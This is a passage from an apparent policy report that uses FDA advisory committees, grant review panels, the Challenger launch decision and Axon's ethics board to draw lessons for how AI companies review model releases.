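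Woodcock argued that even a small amount of dystrophin might help, that the law allowed flexibility for severe diseases, and that refusing a drug that worked would also hurt patients. Her opponents suspected she had other motives. According to Unger, she was already leaning towards approval before the committee met, and she had spoken of Sarepta's need for money to keep developing such drugs. The commissioner, Robert Califf, deferred to her authority as head of the centre, and the FDA approved the drug on 19 September.

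If Unger was right about the timing, the committee had little chance of changing her mind, though a lopsided vote might have made her decision harder to defend. The campaign's effect is also unclear. It failed to win a majority of the committee, and across the meetings Zhang and colleagues studied, statements by public speakers had no association with whether the FDA disagreed with a vote. But that result is an average over hundreds of meetings, few of which drew a campaign like this one.

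The European Medicines Agency refused to approve eteplirsen in 2018. In the United States, the further trial that the FDA required ran years behind schedule. An advisory body's advice can have little effect even when the deciding body accepts its doubts, because the product goes on sale first and the missing evidence arrives late.

### Aducanumab, 2020 and 2021

Biogen developed aducanumab to clear amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. In March 2019 it stopped two large, nearly identical trials because an early analysis predicted failure. After analysing more data, it announced that in one trial, patients on the high dose had declined 22% more slowly than those on a placebo. The other trial showed no benefit.

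FDA staff worked closely with the company over the following year, and the two jointly prepared a largely favourable briefing document for the committee. An FDA statistician disagreed in a separate review. On 6 November 2020 the committee considered whether it was reasonable to treat the successful trial as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members said no, one was uncertain and nobody said yes.

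The Alzheimer's Association had written to the FDA that October to support approval. According to *A review of public comments*, the letter did not mention that Biogen and Eisai, its partner on the drug, had together given the association $1.4 million or more from the 2018 financial year onwards. Some members of patient groups also sit on the advisory committees. *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives* (Kanter and Mankowitz, 2026) notes that the FDA has paid less attention to these representatives' ties to industry-funded groups than to conflicts of interest among scientists.

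The FDA approved aducanumab on 7 June 2021, on different grounds from those the committee had considered. Officials conceded that doubt remained about whether the drug slowed Alzheimer's disease. But it clearly removed amyloid, and they judged this reasonably likely to help patients, which was enough for accelerated approval. They also pointed out that no new kind of Alzheimer's drug had reached the market since 2003. At the committee meeting, an FDA official had told members that the agency was not using amyloid as a stand-in for benefit, and the committee never voted on whether removing amyloid justified approval.

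Three committee members resigned within days of the aducanumab approval. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard, had also been on the eteplirsen committee, and he called the aducanumab decision probably the worst drug approval in recent US history. He also worked on the count of FDA advisory committee votes from 2010 to 2021. In AJMC's *ISPOR panelists ask can the FDA advisory committee process be strengthened*, his co-author Joseph Daval says that the aducanumab controversy prompted their research, and that approvals over a committee's objection came about once a year.

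In April 2022 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, limited coverage of the drug to patients in clinical trials. That December, congressional investigators described the approval process as "rife with irregularities". Biogen gave up the drug in January 2024 and ended the trial meant to confirm its benefit.

The FDA's reasoning about amyloid looks better now than it did in 2021. Two drugs similar to aducanumab, lecanemab and donanemab, later slowed decline modestly in large trials, and the agency granted them full approval after unanimous committee votes. Those trials do not show that aducanumab worked, but they are the kind of evidence the committee had asked for, and companies produced them within a few years.

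### Fewer meetings, then a partial return

Pink Sheet's *No Vote, No Mandate?* reported that Califf, who returned as commissioner in 2022, wanted committees to rely less on what he called "gladiator votes" and more on discussion. A vote can reduce a complicated opinion to one word. But without a vote, outsiders have no result that they can later say officials overrode.

His successor, Marty Makary, cut the number of advisory meetings. The agency held 14 of all kinds in 2025, down from 38 the year before, according to a STAT article reposted by the National Center for Health Research as *As controversial decisions mount, FDA shuns public advisory meetings*. Makary sometimes used panels he had chosen himself. One panel of 12 experts recommended removing boxed warnings from hormone treatments for menopause, and the government announced the change several months later. Zuckerman (2025), in *The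 FDA Commissioner Is Missing the Point of Advisory Committees*, criticised these panels for lacking diversity of opinion and robust reviews of the evidence.

Analysts at the bank Jefferies counted seven FDA decisions in 2025 that followed a committee vote, and the agency went against three of the votes, according to BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. Two were approvals after negative votes and one was a rejection after a positive vote. That is an override rate of 43%, but seven decisions are too few to estimate the underlying rate well. If the true rate were still 12%, three or more overrides in seven decisions would happen by chance about 4% of the time, and if it were 22%, about 18%. The fall in meetings is much firmer evidence of a change.

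The committees resumed work on 1 May 2026 after a nine-month gap. Makary left later that month, and his temporary replacement, Kyle Diamantas, wanted more meetings, according to BioSpace's *FDA has recommitted to adcomms*. In June a committee unanimously backed Moderna's mRNA flu vaccine, which the agency had at first refused to review. BioSpace's *7 FDA decisions to watch for in Q3* (2026) dates the refusal to February and reports that the agency reversed it within days, after strong criticism and a hurried meeting with the company. Moderna's complaints had therefore changed the decision before any committee met.

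Two meetings in late July show that advisory committees do not always agree with FDA staff. FDA reviewers had called the main trial of Replimune's skin cancer treatment "not interpretable", yet committee members voted 10–3 for approval. The day before, the same committee had voted 9–3 against a Duchenne treatment from Capricor, whose chief executive objected to the staff's statistical analysis. According to BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA’s bid to renew trust*, the FDA's deadline for the Replimune decision then passed without an announcement.

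Earlier in July the committee had only four standing members, so unless the FDA filled more permanent seats before the meetings, at least two-thirds of the voters at both were temporary. Another panel narrowly endorsed wider use of four *peptides*, short chains of amino acids, although there was little evidence that they were safe or useful. Fidler (2026), in *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides*, described the vote as a victory for Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s agenda.

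The committees' role could change again. The agency got at least its third leader of the year on 1 December (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*). The rules on advisory committees were much the same under all of them, but the number of meetings depended heavily on who was in charge.

### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

AI companies and the FDA both use specialists to judge products that someone badly wants to sell, based on evidence that comes largely from the developer. Decision-makers at both can usually reject the specialists' advice. The FDA's record makes it plausible that AI executives will usually follow a well-informed panel, and will depart from it most often when its members disagree.

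The FDA's override rates probably do not apply to AI companies, because the people deciding have different interests. An FDA official earns nothing from a drug's sales and may face a congressional hearing if the drug kills people. In the first year after a vote, the FDA tended to be stricter than its advisers. The chief executive of an AI company benefits from a launch and loses customers through delay, so overrides there are more likely to favour release.

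AI companies also do not publish their reviewers' votes. The FDA's approval of aducanumab led to resignations and a congressional investigation, largely because the public knew that no committee member had voted yes. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI's chief executive could release a model against the unanimous advice of the Safety Advisory Group, and the public might never know. Reviewers may speak more frankly if competitors and journalists cannot quote them. Companies could still have reviewers vote simultaneously and in writing, which would take almost no effort and reveal no secrets.

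The other gap is the legal standard. "Substantial evidence" is open to dispute, as Woodcock and Unger showed, but it gave Unger a fixed test to cite and obliged Woodcock to explain how the drug met it. A company's own framework is a weaker constraint, because executives can change the grounds for a release, as the FDA did with aducanumab. A preliminary body might be asked only whether the safeguards work, and the executives might then approve the launch because a competitor already sells something as dangerous. The reviewers would have answered their question correctly without considering the argument that decided the launch. The executives could avoid this by sending any new argument back to the reviewers before deciding, as the FDA could have done in the seven months between the committee's vote on aducanumab and the drug's approval.

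## Grant panels: what a first cut saves and what discussion changes

Researchers have given the same grant applications to several panels and compared the results, which would be hard to do with a drug and FDA committees. Research funding therefore gives unusually clear evidence of how much a recommendation depends on who sits on the panel. Funders also receive more proposals than a panel can discuss, and many drop some after a first look. That first cut may free time for harder cases, but it may also discard good proposals. The discussion that follows may make decisions more accurate or only more uniform.

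### Two ways to make the cut

The National Institutes of Health (NIH) drops some applications just before its panels meet. *An Analysis of Preliminary and Post-Discussion Priority Scores for Grant Applications* (Martin, Kopstein and Janice, 2010) describes the procedure as it stood in January 2009. Three members of a panel, which usually had 20 to 35 scientists, independently scored each application from 1.0 (best) to 5.0 (worst). The panel then set aside roughly the weaker half without discussion. This required unanimous agreement, so any member could keep an application on the agenda. For each remaining application, the three announced their scores, the panel discussed it, and every member scored it privately. The final score was the average of these private scores.

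The panel's score was advisory. An advisory council of scientists and public representatives reviewed the applications again, and the institute that held the money decided what to fund. But an application that the panel had set aside was no longer considered in that round, which made the first cut nearly binding.

From 2012, two biology divisions of the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research outside medicine, made the cut earlier by requiring short preliminary proposals and inviting full ones only from the teams that did best. *Division of Environmental Biology (core programs) (DEB)* (2016), an NSF call for proposals, set deadlines of 23 January for the preliminary proposal and 2 August for the full one. NIH's cut saves only the panel's time, because applicants have already written everything, while NSF's also saves the losing teams the work of a full proposal. But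 a team rejected at the preliminary stage had to wait a year for the next round, and a team that was invited to continue had to write a second document and go through a second review.

How much time such a scheme saves depends on how applicants respond. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 teams apply, a preliminary proposal takes 20 hours to write and a full one takes 100. If the funder invites 25 teams to write full proposals, the applicants spend 4,500 hours instead of 10,000. But more teams may apply because the first form is short. If 222 teams applied and the funder still invited a quarter, the saving would be gone.

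Funding rates can also mislead. Suppose 100 teams apply, 25 are invited to write full proposals, and the money covers five grants. Then 20% of the invited teams succeed, but the overall success rate is still 5%, the same as if all 100 had written full proposals. To judge the scheme, a funder has to count awards against everyone who entered the first stage, and compare the trend with that in similar programmes that kept a single stage over the same years.

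### What a first cut throws away

Reviewers agree about weak proposals much more than about strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers put an application on the same side of a hypothetical funding line 81–82% of the time for the poorer applications and only 33–35% of the time for the top-scoring ones, and that the reviewers' expertise made no difference. The scale explains part of this. Two reviewers who rate an application "fair" and "deficient" both put it below the line, while two who rate it "excellent" and "good" put it on opposite sides. Even so, the result favours a cut that removes only the clearly weak proposals, well away from the funding line.

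A harsher cut would also remove proposals that reviewers disagree about. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, measured how much its reviewers disagree by sending a sample of papers to two independent committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Both times, the second committee rejected about half of the papers the first had accepted, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026). In 2014, the two committees' average scores for the same papers correlated at 0.55, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

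That figure allows a rough estimate of how many of the best papers a first cut would discard. If quality follows a bell curve and three reviewers average scores with random errors as large as those at NeurIPS, keeping the better-scoring half would discard about 4% of the best tenth of papers. Keeping only the top quarter would discard about 20% of them. "Best" here means best in the judgement that reviewers share, so a prejudice they all hold would count as quality.

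NIH reviewers may agree less than that. For *Your comments are meaner than your score*, Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017) recruited 42 experienced NIH reviewers for four mock panels, which drew on one pool of 25 cancer research applications. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Slides by Carnes and Pier (2017), *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, give an alpha of 0.084 for the individual reviewers' scores. If three reviewers with that little agreement chose which half of the applications to discuss, they would discard nearly a fifth of the best tenth.

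The real loss is probably smaller. Every application in the study eventually won funding, some only after revision, so the pool lacked the poor ones that reviewers easily agree on. NIH's unanimity rule should also keep a few applications from being cut. The calculation still suggests that a funder that wants to cut deeply needs more than three opinions on each proposal first.

### Whether the cut frees time for harder cases

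A first cut saves a lot of meeting time. In the January 2009 round, panels in NIH's central review office received 7,503 standard research applications and discussed about half. If each discussion took 15 minutes, as in the mock panels, and 25 people attended, skipping the other half saved roughly 23,000 hours of reviewers' time. The three members assigned to each application still had to read and score it, so the cut did not reduce that work.

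It is less clear that panels spend the saved time where it helps. NIH panels discuss applications in order from the best preliminary score to the worst, so they are freshest for the applications that need their attention least. Martin and colleagues sorted applications by their average score before the meeting and looked at where they finished. They estimated that a score of 1.45 corresponded to about the 12th percentile of all applications, 1.60 to the 19th and 1.75 to the 25th.

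| Average score before the meeting | Finished in a better band | Stayed in the band | Finished in a worse band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00–1.45 (best) | – | 85% | 16% |
| 1.46–1.60 | 34% | 37% | 29% |
| 1.61–1.75 | 26% | 34% | 40% |
| 1.76–3.00 | 13% | 87% | – |

The top row adds to 101% because of rounding. The applications in the two middle bands could go either way, and discussion moved nearly two-thirds of them, so beginning with those applications would be a good use of a panel's time. None of the studies described here measured how long panels spent on close cases before and after they adopted a first cut, so the claim that screening frees attention for hard decisions is plausible but untested.

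The AAAI conference and ASPLOS, a computer systems conference, have used reviews in which a paper must do well on a short version before anyone reads it in full. Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a design that deliberately concentrates effort on this first cut. An AI system rejects papers with basic errors. People who submitted other papers then rank the rest from summaries about a page long, in sets of ten, until twenty different people have ranked each paper. Only 300 of every 1,000 submissions go on to three full reviews.

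The simulated design takes 3.4 expert hours per submission, compared with 6 now. It accepts 95.5% of the papers that rank between the top 3% and the top 10%, compared with 74% now. The gain comes largely from having more readers, because errors cancel out better across twenty quick, independent judgements than across three careful ones.

These results come from a model that Arbuzov and colleagues fitted to the two NeurIPS experiments. No conference has tried the whole design. They had to assume how well people rank papers from summaries, and set the error equal to that of a full review today. They report that the design still does better than today's system under large errors in such assumptions, but that a version requiring less reviewer effort did worse once the reading was noisier than assumed.

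Some outside support comes from the ALMA observatory in Chile, where applicants for telescope time rank one another's short proposals in sets of ten. Across more than 8,000 proposals, their rankings showed the same broad patterns as those of the earlier expert panels. However, ALMA introduced double-anonymous review at the same time as applicant ranking, so nobody can separate the effects of the two changes.

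The simulation assumes that a summary reveals a paper's quality as well as the full text does. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that an unsound paper can have an excellent summary, which is their main reason for starting with an AI check. The same can happen with a safety case. Heron's six reviewers found the untested filter only because they read how the outside testers had done their work.

### How far discussion moves the scores

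Discussion changes most scores a little and some a great deal. The NIH sample covered 1,395 applications discussed by 61 randomly chosen panels. Scores before and after the meeting correlated at 0.78, and the average got slightly worse, from 1.76 to 1.80 (lower is better). Only 4% of scores stayed the same. One application improved from 2.60 to 1.43, which took it from no hope of funding to a very good chance, and another worsened from 1.70 to 2.90.

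The paper's headline figure is that discussion had a practical effect on 13.3% of applications, meaning those that moved by at least 0.15 and finished at 1.75 or better. This is an odd measure of influence because it leaves out the applications that discussion pushed out of the running, such as the one that worsened to 2.90. A count of applications that crossed a funding line at 1.60 in either direction, reconstructed from the paper's percentages, also comes to about one in eight. The headline figure is therefore about right, though partly by luck.

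Other funders have similar results. Carpenter, Sullivan and colleagues (2015), in *A retrospective analysis of the effect of discussion*, compared scores before and after discussion at a US federal funding programme. Its panels met in person in 2009 and 2010 and by telephone in 2011 and 2012, according to the systematic review *Peer review of health research funding proposals*. The telephone panels had 7 to 12 experts and at least one lay reviewer. In earlier work cited in *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*, the funding status of 10–13% of proposals changed between the start and end of discussion.

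In the European Union's Marie Curie programme, the largest sample of all, discussion seems to have changed less. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, analysed 24,897 proposals from 2007 to 2013. Three experts scored each proposal separately, then met to agree on a common score. That score was very close to the average of their separate scores, even for the roughly 14% of proposals on which at least one expert disagreed with the others. The same three people did both steps, whereas at NIH about twenty new voters join for the second. Some of the score changes at NIH may therefore come from the added votes, and would have happened even if the newcomers had read the reviews without any discussion.

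### More uniform, or more accurate

In the mock panels, discussion raised agreement within each panel from almost nothing to an alpha of 0.67, near the lowest level that statisticians accept for tentative conclusions. The researchers had predicted that discussion would also bring the panels closer to each other, but after the meetings, agreement between panels that had discussed the same application was –0.05, no better than chance. An applicant who saw only one panel's shared view could not have known that another panel had reached a different one.

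Pier and colleagues trace part of this to what they call score calibration talk, in which members discuss what a score should mean. For example, one member says that an application with two serious gaps cannot be a 2, others adjust their scores, and the panel develops its own standard. Reviewers did need a shared standard, since Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, examined written critiques as well as scores and concluded that the result depended more on the reviewer than on the research. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, reports that each reviewer was consistent, but different reviewers gave different scores for the same number of weaknesses.

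The finding that panels moved apart needs some caution. Only applications that passed the first cut got final scores, and these were similar to one another, which lowers measured agreement. There were also only four panels, one of them an eight-person video meeting. The safer reading is that discussion produced agreement within each panel but not between panels. In an earlier trial at the Academy of Finland, thirty reviewers were split at random into two panels that judged the same 65 applications, and there too discussion did not make the results more reliable.

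Some of the agreement within panels probably comes from deference. *Laughter and the Chair* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2019) describes how panel members anchor their scores to those the assigned reviewers announce. In the 2009 sample, 80% of final scores stayed within the range set by the first three reviewers. Members voted privately, as FDA advisers do, but they had already heard three colleagues' scores, so the FDA's simultaneous vote would not have removed that influence. *NIH peer review*, a study of racial disparities in scores, found that only 43% of assigned reviewers who changed their overall score after discussion also changed their scores on the separate criteria, such as significance or method. The others may have changed their minds about the criteria without updating those scores, or they may have moved towards the group without changing their minds about any criterion.

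None of this evidence settles whether discussion makes decisions more accurate. A direct test would follow projects for years and check whether their results matched the scores after discussion better than the scores before it. The nearest evidence covers only final scores. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed 102,740 funded grants that had ranked in the best 20% and found that rank within that group was a poor predictor of productivity, as measured by citations. The fine distinctions panels argue about near the top therefore have little to do with later success by that measure. The study does not test whether panels can tell good work from bad, because rejected projects left no results to compare.

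Choosing reviewers more carefully may not make reviews much more consistent. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, examined 134,991 reviews for four Norwegian funders and tested whether agreement varied with factors including reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to one another. Several links were statistically significant, but most were small.

### Where the comparison with a deployment board breaks down

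A grant panel ranks many proposals for a fixed sum of money, so when it wrongly rejects a good project, it can fund another that is often nearly as good. A deployment board judges each model against a standard and can approve all of them or none, so no comparable gain offsets a false approval. Agreement statistics also count mistakes in either direction equally, which makes sense for grants near the funding line but little sense for a model that might help someone build a weapon.

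A funder's first cut drops the proposals that look worst, so its typical error is a lost opportunity. A referral rule, or Microsoft's benchmark screen, instead drops the models that look harmless and sends the worrying ones for further study. By the arithmetic used above, a screen as noisy as three NeurIPS reviewers that cleared the safer-looking half of models would also clear about 4% of the most dangerous tenth without further review. Benchmarks are more repeatable than reviewers' opinions, but a danger they do not measure would get through every time.

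Grant applicants do not attend the panel's discussion. At NIH panels, other scientists argue for a proposal, usually with nothing to gain from the award, and NIH bars members with a conflict of interest from voting. When panelists change their minds, we learn what discussion among peers can do, but little about what happens when a senior executive with a launch date joins the conversation.

The evidence on standards carries over better. If experienced scientists cannot agree on how many weaknesses make an application a 3, a safety group has no reason to expect its members to agree on what "sufficient safeguards" means. Without a standard set beforehand, they will settle on a meaning during the meeting, and another group, or the same group next year, may settle on a different one. Writing down the pass mark before the test results arrive would limit this. So would occasionally giving the same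 safety case to two groups that do not talk to each other. With only a handful of major releases a year, these duplicate reviews could never produce statistics like those from NeurIPS, but even one disagreement would give executives reason not to treat a unanimous finding as certain.

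## Two warnings overridden: the Challenger launch and Axon's armed drone

Grant reviewers seldom have to argue with people on a deadline, but the engineers who tried to postpone the launch of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 did. Their own managers and their company's largest customer opposed them, and they were overruled in a single evening. In 2022, outside advisers to Axon, the American company that makes Taser stun guns, voted against a small trial of an armed drone. A few weeks later, Axon's chief executive announced a much larger armed-drone plan.

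### Four levels of review

The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* describes how NASA decided that a shuttle was ready to fly. The review started with the companies that built the parts and ended at NASA headquarters:

1. At Level IV, each contractor certified in writing that its part was ready. Morton Thiokol, in Utah, did this for the motors of the two solid rocket boosters.
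2. At Level III, NASA's project managers checked the contractors' work. Lawrence Mulloy managed the booster project at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, and Stanley Reinartz was his superior.
3. At Level II, Arnold Aldrich, who ran the shuttle programme from Houston, reviewed the whole vehicle.
4. At Level I, Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters, chaired the final review about two weeks before launch.

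A Mission Management Team then took over for the last 48 hours, and NASA encouraged everyone to report new problems until the launch itself.

Four sets of reviewers were meant to catch dangerous faults, but the upper levels relied mainly on Marshall and Thiokol for what they knew about the boosters. Each booster came in segments, and rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints. Since December 1982 NASA had listed the seals as a part with no backup whose failure could destroy the shuttle. In July 1985, after a flight on which one seal had failed and gas had eroded the second, NASA placed a constraint on further launches. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. Neither Moore nor Aldrich knew about the constraint or the waivers, and the readiness papers for Challenger, several inches thick, did not mention the O-rings.

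### The evening of 27 January

High winds stopped a launch attempt on 27 January, and NASA rescheduled the launch for the next morning. Forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time. Thiokol's engineers worried that cold, stiff O-rings would take too long to seal the joints when the motors ignited. Roger Boisjoly, the company's seal expert, compared sealing a joint with a cold O-ring to pushing a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

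On a first call at 5:45 p.m., Reinartz's deputy, Judson Lovingood, thought Thiokol was asking for a delay, and he suggested warning Aldrich. Reinartz thought Thiokol was only raising questions that needed looking into. He later confirmed to the commission that the decision not to take the matter to Level II was his.

The main call began at 8:45 p.m. and linked Utah, Alabama and the launch site in Florida. Thiokol's charts showed that the worst leak of soot past a seal had happened on the coldest flight so far, when the O-rings were at about 53°F (12°C). Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, recommended against launching with the O-rings any colder than that. Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at Thiokol, told Mulloy that he could not recommend a launch against his engineers' advice. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation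 but would not launch over the contractor's objection.

The warning had worked at that point, but NASA's managers then challenged the evidence. Soot had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, so temperature did not obviously explain the damage. When somebody asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he could not. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch. McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, remembered Mulloy asking whether he was supposed to wait until April. Mulloy told the commission that he might have used some of those words, but doubted that they went out over the phone line.

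Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and Thiokol muted its line for about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, kept making their case with sketches and photographs until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior executive in the room, said they had to make a management decision and told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth executive then agreed to recommend launching. They reasoned that an O-ring could lose three times as much material as on the worst earlier flight and still seal, and that the second ring would hold if the first did not.

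The executives did have a technical argument. Mason testified that the caucus had discussed tests in which O-rings sealed even with large pieces cut out of them. But Lund's explanation for changing his mind had little to do with those tests. Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its motors were ready, he said, and that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Nobody could prove that the seals would fail, because the joints had held on every earlier flight, even when seals were damaged.

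Kilminster read out the new recommendation at about 11 p.m. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing. According to Understanding Society's *O-rings and production pressure* (2019), which draws on McDonald's memoir, McDonald refused to sign it, so Kilminster signed it in Utah and faxed it. In Florida, McDonald kept arguing for a delay, and the NASA managers told him they would pass on his concerns in an advisory capacity.

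Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich at about 11:30 p.m. and discussed the ice on the launch pad and the ships that would recover the boosters, but not the seals. At 5 a.m. they told Marshall's director, William Lucas, that Thiokol had raised a concern and resolved it. Lucas was outside the formal launch chain and told nobody above him. Moore, Aldrich and the launch director all testified that they had not known about Thiokol's objection. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 a.m. and broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard.

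### An override that looked like agreement

On paper, the contractor recommended launching and every level above it agreed. Anyone counting disagreements between first reviewers and final deciders, as researchers do with FDA committees, would have recorded Challenger as an agreement.

Thiokol in effect had a veto, so the override took place inside Thiokol, the first reviewing body. Hardy had said he would not launch without the contractor's consent, so the shuttle could fly the next morning only if Thiokol changed its answer. The four people who could change it were also responsible for keeping NASA's business. An AI company that made its preliminary body's findings binding would have the same problem if a member's manager could take over the vote. The executives above would then see only a favourable finding.

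The Rogers Commission thought it highly unlikely that the top officials would have launched had they known all the facts, and the launch director testified that he would not have. Aldrich's response to a different warning on the morning of the launch gives some reason to doubt this. Rockwell, which built the orbiter, feared that ice on the launch pad would damage its heat-resistant tiles. At the 9 a.m. meeting, its managers told Aldrich that they could not assure him it was safe to fly. He went ahead after NASA's engineers calculated that the falling ice would miss the orbiter.

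The commission found that the ice had not caused the accident, and that Rockwell's recommendation was too ambiguous to count as a refusal. "'Maybe' isn't an answer," one of its members, General Donald Kutyna, told Rocco Petrone, the president of Rockwell's Space Transportation Systems Division. Thiokol's original recommendation would have been harder for Aldrich to discount because it specified a temperature. But he heard Rockwell's doubts in person that morning and still launched, so hearing Thiokol's warning would not have guaranteed a delay.

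### Gradual acceptance, or pressure from a customer

In *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1998) reconstructs NASA's decisions about the boosters from 1977 onwards, using more than 200,000 NASA and contractor documents. She concludes that the managers broke no rules, and rejects most people's explanation that they knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. In an essay looking back on the research, she calls the accident a matter of "mistake, not misconduct".

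Vaughan finds the cause in the earlier flights. Each time a shuttle came back with a damaged seal, the engineers and managers first treated the damage as a new danger, then analysed it, found a local cause, fixed that and declared the remaining risk acceptable. Several flights without damage usually followed. Steadily worsening damage might have alarmed them, but the damage was irregular, and each decision made the next one easier. She calls this the *normalization of deviance*. People higher up did not notice, because the shuttle had 60 million parts and they could only question what the booster group presented.

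Schedule pressure is also a factor in Vaughan's account, and it affected the engineers as well as the managers. Thiokol's engineers set themselves a deadline so that NASA could decide before its costly overnight preparations began. They divided up the charts and faxed them without checking them together, and NASA's managers found errors. After the accident, two commission investigators who were not engineers plotted temperature against seal damage for every flight and found a clear connection. Thiokol's engineers had the data but never made that chart. Vaughan reports that all but one of the engineers left the call expecting more damage to the seals, but not a disaster.

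*The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of the Marshall centre, goes further than Vaughan in defending the managers. It argues that the commission oversimplified events and that Marshall's staff had studied the joints and sincerely believed them safe. But it also records that in January 1979 two Marshall engineers, John Miller and Leon Ray, called the joint design "completely unacceptable". A month later the company that made the O-rings told Ray it was surprised they had worked so well. Managers gave more weight to full test firings, in which the joints had not leaked, so the gradual acceptance of the design began with a decision to set aside expert advice.

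In a review of Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Meiksins (1997) finds her account of the accident mostly persuasive but makes two objections. First, following the rules does not show that people acted in good faith, so her argument tends to assume what it needs to prove. Second, she had limited access to events at Thiokol, where engineers may have been more worried than the documents show. Meiksins suggests that the unequal relationship between customer and contractor shaped the discussion.

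McDonald's memoir supports that last suggestion. NASA was considering a second supplier and had delayed signing its next large order, and the two together could have cost Thiokol more than a billion dollars. The commission also concluded that Thiokol reversed itself "to accommodate a major customer". Mason denied that the NASA managers' remarks had made much difference to him. Vaughan points out that even NASA's harshest critics, including McDonald and Boisjoly, did not accuse anyone of knowingly breaking safety rules that night to stay on schedule.

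Vaughan better explains the years before the launch, including why a 53°F limit seemed unreasonable to people who had flown 24 times without one. The customer relationship better explains the half hour on mute, when the company changed its answer even though its engineers had not changed their opinion. The two explanations call for different remedies. A rule against overriding engineers would have helped on 27 January, but only an outsider who read all six waivers together could have stopped the gradual acceptance of risk.

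### A separate route upward

After the accident, NASA created a safety office at headquarters whose head reported directly to the agency's administrator, and set up a confidential reporting system run by an outside contractor. Neither prevented the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. A piece of insulating foam hit its wing during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not get them, and all seven astronauts died on the way home. The investigators found that NASA had come to accept falling foam much as it had accepted damaged O-rings, and that its safety staff depended on the shuttle programme for money.

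NASA then gave *technical authority* to specialists in engineering, safety and crew health. They report separately from the managers responsible for the schedule, and a manager needs their approval to waive a technical requirement. NASA also adopted a formal dissent procedure that lets someone who thinks a decision is seriously wrong ask for a review at the next level up. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, where they differ and what each recommends, and the dispute can go as far as the administrator. If time is short, they can present the dispute in person and write it up later.

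Under these rules, Mulloy could not have kept a formal dissent at Level III just because he considered the matter settled. But someone would still have had to declare the dissent, and Boisjoly's employer had muted the phone line from the room he was in. A separate route for dissent is most useful to people whose pay doesn't depend on the managers they are bypassing.

The new system was tested in June 2006, as NASA prepared to launch the shuttle Discovery. NASA's chief engineer and head of safety both recorded a "no-go" because foam could still come off parts of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard their reasons and decided to launch. The two officials did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

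Griffin also overrode a warning, but he was accountable for the decision and knew who objected and why. The safe landing does not prove that he was right, since NASA had also come to trust the O-rings because of safe landings.

### Axon's ethics board

Axon sells Tasers, body cameras and software to police forces. Its AI ethics board of academics, lawyers, activists and former police officers could only advise the company. The Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022) credits the board with some influence. Axon had kept facial recognition out of its products and withdrawn a tool for collecting data from social media. It had also sometimes rejected the board's advice.

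Axon told the board in 2021 about Project ION, a Taser that could be mounted on a drone or robot, according to the Policing Project's *Report on Axon Enterprise's Proposal* (2023). The company wanted to run a small pilot in which police would use the drone only where an officer might otherwise fire a gun. After more than a year of discussion, the board voted 8–4 against the pilot in May 2022. Its members knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible pilot would need and began writing a public report.

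On 24 May a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's founder and chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones, linked to surveillance cameras, to station in schools and other public places. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) quotes him comparing the drones to fire sprinklers, which limit a disaster when they cannot prevent it. AI News' *Axon AI ethics board resign taser drone announcement* (2022) quotes his complaint that after each shooting "we get stuck in fruitless debates."

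The board had never considered using the drones against mass shooters, so Smith was both rejecting its advice on the pilot and replacing the proposal it had reviewed with a larger one. The FDA similarly approved aducanumab on grounds its committee had not voted on. Members learned of the plan before the announcement and pleaded with the company to pull back. They wrote that Axon had broken its commitment to consult them and appeared to be trading on the shootings at Uvalde and in Buffalo.

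Nine members resigned on 6 June. Only eight had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine had either supported it or not voted. A member who accepted a narrow trial could consistently object to a company that skipped its own review. Miles Brundage, who then worked on policy at OpenAI, was one of the nine.

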